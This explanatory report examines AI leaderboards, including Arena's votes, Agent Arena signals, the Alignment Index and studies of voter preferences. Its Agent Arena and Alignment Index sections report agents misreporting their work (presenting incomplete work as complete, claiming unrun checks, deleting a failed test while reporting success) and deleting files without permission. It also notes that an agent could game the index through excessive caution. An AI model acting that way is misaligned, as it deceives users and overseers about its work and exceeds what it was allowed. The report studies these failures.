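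- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with a baseline that usually gives every model equal weight:

```
effect of model j = average outcome with j - mean of all models' average outcomes
```

If three models succeeded in 60%, 50% and 40% of tasks, their effects would be +10, 0 and -10 percentage points. Random assignment prevents one model from getting easier work than another. Arena averages the effects across the signals and gives recent sessions more weight. The method needs no extra votes. Arena recorded about 128,000 sessions in one week.

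Bash recovery and tool hallucination depend on what happens on the computer, so a friendly tone can't improve them. The other three signals depend on users' reactions. A pleasant agent could collect more approvals and praise for the same work, much as a flattering version of ChatGPT did well in users' ratings. An agent could also win approval by hiding a failure. Arena noticed that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and none of the five signals directly penalised this.

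Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, using three signals that Arena's *Product Changelog* lists as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. According to IT之家, an unauthorised action is one the user did not ask for, false attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source, and deceptive completion means falsely claiming to have finished a task. Counting these requires comparing the agent's behaviour with the user's instructions, the original source or the session record, regardless of whether the user was satisfied.

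Arena found that newer models generally did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had not run.

Such failures are uncommon, which makes it hard to rank models by them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a separate study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. If Arena's sessions were split evenly among models, each model would have about 3,300. At a failure rate of 2%, two models' rates would have to differ by about 0.7 percentage points before the gap was clearly more than chance.

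A developer could improve its score on the index by making its agent overly cautious. An agent that asks permission for every step and claims very little will rarely do any of the three things, but it will be tiresome to use. Buyers would need to read the index alongside a measure of how much work the agent completes.

Arena's first agent safety leaderboard, from December 2026, also scores actions. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each five times on 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment. Other AI models graded the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action, which a reader who saw only the final message would have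 missed.

The safety board uses a fixed set of requests, although Arena argued in October that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. The Alignment Index avoids that problem by using ordinary sessions, but it can only record failures that occur in them.

Since July 2026, Arena has also had a separate chat leaderboard that combines people's preferences with the factual accuracy of the answers. This addresses confident wrong answers more directly than correcting for length does.

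### A ranking for each user

All these boards still produce one order for everybody. Fradkin and colleagues used their model of Arena voters' tastes to estimate the benefit of giving different users different models. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with varying tastes. For each user and prompt, the model assigns every answer a utility, V, based on its accuracy, its style and the model that wrote it. The predicted win rate of a strategy is then

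```
win rate = average of σ(V_chosen - V_Gemini)
```

where σ is the logistic function. The comparison is with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user.

| Strategy | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Choose the best answer to each prompt for the average user | 54% |
| Give each user one model for all prompts | 55% |
| Choose the best answer for each user and prompt | 65% |
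| Tell Gemini the user's preferences | 68% |
| Choose from original and instructed answers by six models | 77% |

Gemini ranked first, but if each user had to keep one model, 53% would be better off with a different one. The last two rows use only 100 prompts. Instructing Gemini produced a gain over a fresh answer without instructions, and 42% of that gain came from how users feel about links.

These gains are harder to get in practice. Choosing the best answer for a user requires ten models to answer every prompt. Part of the benefit comes from having ten attempts, since choosing from ten Gemini answers gave a win rate of 61%. When the researchers had to pick a model before seeing any answers, the win rate fell to between 50 and 54%. A platform must also learn each user's tastes. After 40 simulated choices, it could close 58% of the gap between choosing for the average user and choosing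 for the individual. Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes, so nobody has confirmed that real users would prefer the results.

Arena already offers a router called Max, which Arena says picks a model based on the prompt. That is closer to the strategy with the 54% win rate than to the personal ones.

Personal rankings would make it harder for a developer to win over everyone with one style, but they would give style more influence. The models chosen for individual users averaged 63 on an index of capability tests, compared with 70 for Gemini. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. A system that followed those users' tastes would favor models whose style they liked, even when the answers were wrong.

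### How the designs compare

| Design | Cost | Resistance to style | Openness | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL Showdown | One extra answer per vote | Moderate, through three corrections | Method public, votes withheld | Tone and other uncorrected features |
| Expert prompts | Ordinary votes, but fewer prompts qualify | Low without style control | Arena describes its comparison publicly | Experts also like long answers |
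| WildBench | Low, with an AI judge | Moderate | Tasks and checklists public | The judge can miss errors |
| DSArena | Two analyses per vote, averaging 12 minutes each | Low | Method and ratings public | Charts and tables win votes |
| Agent Arena | No extra votes, but many sessions | High for two original signals, lower for three | Formula and definitions public | Users may approve of a bluff |
| Alignment Index | Someone must label 90,000 sessions | High | Signals and leading models public | Favours timid agents |
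| Personal rankings | Up to ten answers per prompt, plus learning each user's tastes | None, because they follow users' tastes | Study based largely on public Arena votes | May serve errors to users who don't mind them |

### Training against a correction

Grok 4.1 reached first place under style control with a marked change in tone, and style corrections became less useful on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Both are what one would expect if developers were training around the corrections, but neither proves that they were.

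Arena has shown that training models for its voters can work well. In October 2026, it reported training image models on 5 million of its votes together with rubrics (explicit lists of criteria). One of these models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard. Rubrics, like votes, can therefore be used as training targets. This may be harmless for images, since much of their purpose is to be liked.

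In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which use reward models built from millions of votes to rate new models before enough people have voted. A developer with a similar reward model could train against it. The small Llama model that topped Arena-Hard's second version was likewise trained with a different judge from the leaderboard's.

In another, more encouraging experiment, Arena had AI agents test applications by using them, and rewarded the model that built the applications based only on those interactions. The model gained 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of battles against its earlier version. People preferred the results even though the reward did not come from their votes, so the training probably improved something they noticed when using the applications.

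How long a measure stays useful once developers train against it depends on whether the easiest way to improve it also helps users. Developers can most easily reduce an agent's calls to nonexistent tools by teaching it which tools exist, which helps users, but the easiest way to earn more praise may be to make the agent more charming. Counts of nonexistent tool calls and similar measures should therefore stay useful for longer, but they cover only a small part of what makes an agent useful.

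Another way to resist tuning is to keep changing the measures. When Arena launched Agent Arena, it said it would add signals and retire old ones, and it redefined the signals on 18 November 2026, less than six months later. Frequent changes give developers less time to train for any one definition. But they also make scores from different months hard to compare, and they leave Arena to decide what counts as good work even though some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

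## Whether arena rank predicts what people use

A leaderboard that rewards style could still predict which models people choose, because they may want the same style from their everyday chatbot as from an anonymous answer on Arena. Graduate students who rechecked early battles for Chiang and colleagues mostly agreed with the votes, so the votes are not random. But use is harder to predict than votes, because people outside Arena know which company made a chatbot, may have to pay for it, and often already have a favourite.

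### How much intelligence and style each contribute

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used 85,257 battles from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate what voters value. The study gives each answer a utility, a number for how much the user likes it:

```
utility = (style weights × the answer's style)
        + (capability weights × the model's capabilities)
        + the model's other appeal
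        + chance
```

Style includes length, formatting, emoji, tone, reading difficulty and how confident the answer sounds. Capabilities include the model's score on an index of standard benchmarks and whether it reasons before answering. Voters pick the answer with the higher utility, or press "both are bad" if neither is good enough. The weights on style and capabilities can differ between users and kinds of prompt.

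Caoui separates intelligence from style in two steps. The first step estimates the style weights and one overall strength per model, much as style control does, which is possible because each model's answers vary in style. The second step compares those strengths with the models' benchmark scores. When style was the same, a ten-point lead on the 100-point benchmark index corresponded to winning about 58% of the votes that picked a winner. The experimental Maverick's estimated strength was higher than the public Maverick's but lower than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before.

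Caoui then calculated how satisfied users would be with the models available in July 2024 and in July 2025 if they could pick the best one for each prompt. Caoui also did this for a hypothetical market in which the 2025 models wrote in the average style of the 2024 ones.

| Models available | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| July 2024 models | 4.60 |
| July 2025 models with 2024 style | 5.66 |
| July 2025 models as released | 6.35 |

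The improvement that remains without the change in style is the part Caoui attributes to intelligence:

```
(5.66 - 4.60) / (6.35 - 4.60) ≈ 0.61
```

Intelligence accounts for 61% of the average user's gain and style for 39%. If users stick to one company for everything, intelligence's share is 58%. That share also varies by task, from 71% for coding to 56% for practical guidance, such as advice on a personal problem.

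The 61% could be too low, because Caoui counts length as style although a longer answer may be more complete. It could also be too high. Any charm that the style measures miss probably counts towards intelligence, and so does having more models to choose from. Satisfaction with a set of models follows the formula

```
satisfaction = ln(sum of e^utility over all available models) + constant
```

Doubling the number of equally good models would therefore add ln 2, or 0.69, about 40% of the gain from 2024 to 2025. Caoui acknowledges that the share attributed to intelligence includes the arrival of new models.

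Models changed their style a lot between the two periods. The average answer grew from 563 tokens to 995, the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18, and the share of answers with emoji went from 2% to 15%. Caoui treats voters' liking for such changes as a benefit to consumers, while Arena's critics would call some of them tuning for votes. The data fit both descriptions, because a vote shows only that somebody preferred an answer when they read it.

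Caoui also estimates the dollar value of the improvement, but this estimate is more doubtful. The study applies a 38% rise in satisfaction to a survey estimate that the average American user valued chatbots at $98 a month in 2024, which gives a gain of about $37. The 38%, unlike the 61%, depends on where the satisfaction scale has its zero. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports the same $98 average from a survey in July 2025, at the end of Caoui's period. If that date is right, the gain shrinks to about $27. The median in that survey was $3.40, so a minority who valued chatbots very highly pulled up the average.

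### The board in November 2026

Google held the first three places on Arena's default text board in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon 1,520 and Gemini 4 Neon 1,513. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,511, and Anthropic's models took the next six places. Carbon's margin of error was 10 points either way, so its 7-point lead over Argon could be luck. The tenth model, at 1,501, would win about 46% of its battles against Carbon.

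No OpenAI model was in the top 15 of the text ranking that Arena (2026) published for 22 November, and the lowest score in that group was 1,493. On Arena's separate ranking for software prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol was 11th and GPT-6 Astra was 15th. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had come out that week and may not have had enough votes to appear in the text ranking.

OpenAI had also trailed in the spring. *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), the bank MUFG's copy of Arena's ranking for 8 April, lists Claude Opus 4.6 first and OpenAI's best model sixth. By November, Opus 4.6 was eighth, 24 points behind the new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. With that gap, Gemini 4 Carbon would win only 53% of battles between the two.

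Models rank differently on more demanding work. On Arena's web development leaderboard, OpenAI's newest models are in the top ten, and much of the order at the top of the text leaderboard is reversed.

| Model | Text rank | Web development rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 26 | 21 |
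| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in top 15 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Not in top 15 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to -1 for opposite ones. It starts from the difference between each model's two positions. For the seven models with a number in both columns, renumbered from 1 to 7, the squared differences add up to 26:

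```
ρ = 1 - 6 × 26 / (7 × (7² - 1)) ≈ 0.54
```

That apparent moderate agreement comes entirely from the gap between the four American models and the three Chinese ones. The correlation is -0.8 within the American group and -1 within the Chinese group. The text board ranked the stronger group above the weaker one, but its order within each group was nearly backwards. The exact figures mean little because there are so few models and several scores are within the margin of error. Some models also ran at different effort settings on the two boards.

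On Agent Arena, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.4% over the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh. Fable 5.2 was seventh on the text board, so that board would have been a poor starting point for choosing a model to run an agent.

### Benchmarks can miss what users dislike

Tests with known answers don't reliably predict what people like either. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on the firm's combined index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Ten days later, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that most feedback on Astra was negative. Users found it brilliant at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. Mowshowitz adds that it seems "very good at going after what an AI grader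 will regard highly".

People who comment on a new model online are not a random sample of its users. But Sam Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI still had work to do to make its models "nice to work with". A leaderboard of human votes could reveal this kind of weakness when a benchmark of hard problems does not.

Arena's voters also seem to have shared the tastes of the ChatGPT users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A version of GPT-4o from 26 March 2025 still ranked 101st on the board in November 2026, ahead of GPT-5 at high effort (113th) and GPT-5 Chat (126th). Voters didn't know which model they were reading, so attachment to a familiar name can't explain their preference.

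GPT-4o is one of the better examples of Arena's ranking matching what people wanted, but the ranking did not predict how many people would keep using the model. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, though OpenAI offered it only to paying users.

### Users and business customers

Google led Arena's text board at the end of every month in late 2025, but ChatGPT had more users. It had about 800 million weekly users, while the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT led by at least 150 million. Among businesses, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic was well ahead of Google.

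Google therefore ranked first on the leaderboard but behind a rival in both markets. A rank correlation would add nothing to this, because three companies can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect match between rank and use would happen by chance one time in six.

Arena rank may be better at predicting which company is gaining users than which has the most. The Gemini app grew quickly while Google led the leaderboard, but Google's image model Nano Banana came out in the same period, so the growth may have had little to do with Google's text models.

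Habit alone could keep rank and use apart for a long time. Suppose a fraction r of users reconsider their choice of chatbot each month, and everyone else stays where they are. A chatbot's share of users then changes like this:

```
new share = (1 - r) × old share + r × share of those reconsidering who choose it
```

In a hypothetical market with two companies, a newcomer starts with 20% of users. Each month, 5% of all users reconsider which company to use, and 55% of those choose the newcomer. The newcomer would have 25% of users after three months and 36% after a year, so it would still be the smaller company even though most people who reconsidered chose it.

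Few models stay ahead long enough to change many people's habits. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the organisation's index of capability tests for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A company can keep its lead for longer by releasing one strong model after another.

Distribution also affects which models people use. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and email, and they may never compare it with anything else. Caoui lists distribution among the things that Arena's votes leave out, along with switching costs, brand and reputation.

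### What developers and businesses pay for

Companies that build software on AI models can switch models more easily than someone with years of ChatGPT conversations. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied these companies' usage on Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models. The leading models changed often, and no single model dominated every kind of work. One overall ranking can't predict usage in such a market very well, even if it measures average quality perfectly.

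Most firms still used one model for the great majority of their work, according to Caoui's summary of the same study. The two findings can both be true if firms have different needs, or if a firm moves nearly all its work at once when it switches.

Votes on Arena don't reflect price, because voters pay nothing. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort scored 1,502 and cost a median of $0.46 per task. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 1,493 and cost about $0.01. Voters would prefer the Claude model in about 51% of battles. A business with a million similar tasks would pay roughly $460,000 to use Claude and $10,000 to use Muse Spark, so it might reasonably choose the lower-ranked model.

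Price explains less of the market than this example suggests. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. Yet Caoui describes a study by Nagle and Yue which found that closed models dominated OpenRouter, and that users kept choosing them even when an open model was cheaper and did better on benchmarks.

*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a newsletter analysis by whoisnnamdi, supports the same conclusion. Price explained only about 5% of the variation in usage when the model and the company hosting it were held constant. When xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 at heavily subsidised prices, sometimes free, demand for other models did not change. A newsletter is weaker evidence than a research paper, but the findings are consistent with developers staying with a model they trust or one that their software already works with.

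A developer may also run a model at a different setting from the one that earned its best rank. Arena lists GPT-5.1 at high effort in 79th place and ordinary GPT-5.1 in 106th, so someone who picks the model for its higher rank and then runs it on the cheaper setting gets a version that voters liked less.

### Why a first vote and long use can differ

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model performs in long, consequential work. They offer no new data and rely mainly on *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But Arena's conversations are short. They averaged 1.31 user messages in Caoui's data, so most people voted after a single answer.

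A person who votes that quickly hasn't yet tried the chatbot's recipe or sent the email it wrote. They also don't know whether it will remember what they told it last week, and Caoui suggests that this kind of memory may matter for many everyday uses.

People can also tire of a style. Being complimented on a question may be pleasant at first but is probably irritating by the fiftieth time. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 did well in A/B tests but drew complaints as soon as everyone had it.

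Arena's voters also differ from most chatbot users. Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and enthusiastic early adopters, who may notice small differences in quality or formatting that other people would miss. Maths and coding made up 21% of their English conversations. On ChatGPT, the share of such requests fell from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025. Caoui corrects for the difference in topics but not in people. SEAL Showdown, which has different voters, ranked GPT-5 Chat first while Google led Arena.

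Arena rankings also average over people with different preferences. In Caoui's estimates, users broadly agree on the value of benchmark performance, but their tastes in formatting and tone vary a lot. A ranking can reflect the average voter's preferences accurately and still be a poor guide for someone who dislikes emoji. The best model also depends on the task. Higher scores on coding benchmarks helped a model win votes on maths and coding prompts, but counted against it on at least half of the writing prompts.

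A more direct test would be to follow the same people from their first vote to the chatbot they eventually use. Arena's public data from 2025 can't be used for this, because it identifies users only within a single session.

### Voters who become harder to please

The older Arena data does allow researchers to follow voters over time. Chen and colleagues, whose study of unchanged models found a steady rise in "both are bad" votes, used it to check whether individual people had become stricter or whether stricter people had joined. They describe the vote with a simple rule, where q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept:

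```
"both are bad" if the larger of q_A and q_B is below r
```

The share of these votes rose in all 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Voters may have become more demanding or noticed more faults. Worse answers are an unlikely cause, because the models had not changed.

Individual voters became stricter. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, and by 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair again. Newcomers were also stricter the later they arrived, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each later month. The data uses internet addresses to identify voters, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

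The rise seems to reflect a slow change in what people expect from any chatbot. Harder prompts don't seem to explain it, because it also appeared on easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. People also didn't become harsher just after seeing a strong model in their previous battle.

Voters' expectations kept pace with improvements in the models. The average model in August 2024 would have won about 78% of its battles against the average model of May 2023, a lead of about 220 Arena points. Yet over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

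An Arena score may not predict use because it measures only how a chatbot compares with other models. People can stop using a chatbot that no longer meets their expectations even if its position against other models hasn't changed, so a company that relies on its score could miss growing dissatisfaction. Complaints could also mislead the company into thinking its model had got worse when only users' expectations had changed.

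Chen and colleagues propose checking votes against pairs of models that never change. They used other models' pairs to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. After they corrected for this, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. Arena could publish such a measure beside its scores, but it would have to keep some old models in its battles. Its current rules let it retire models that newer ones have replaced.
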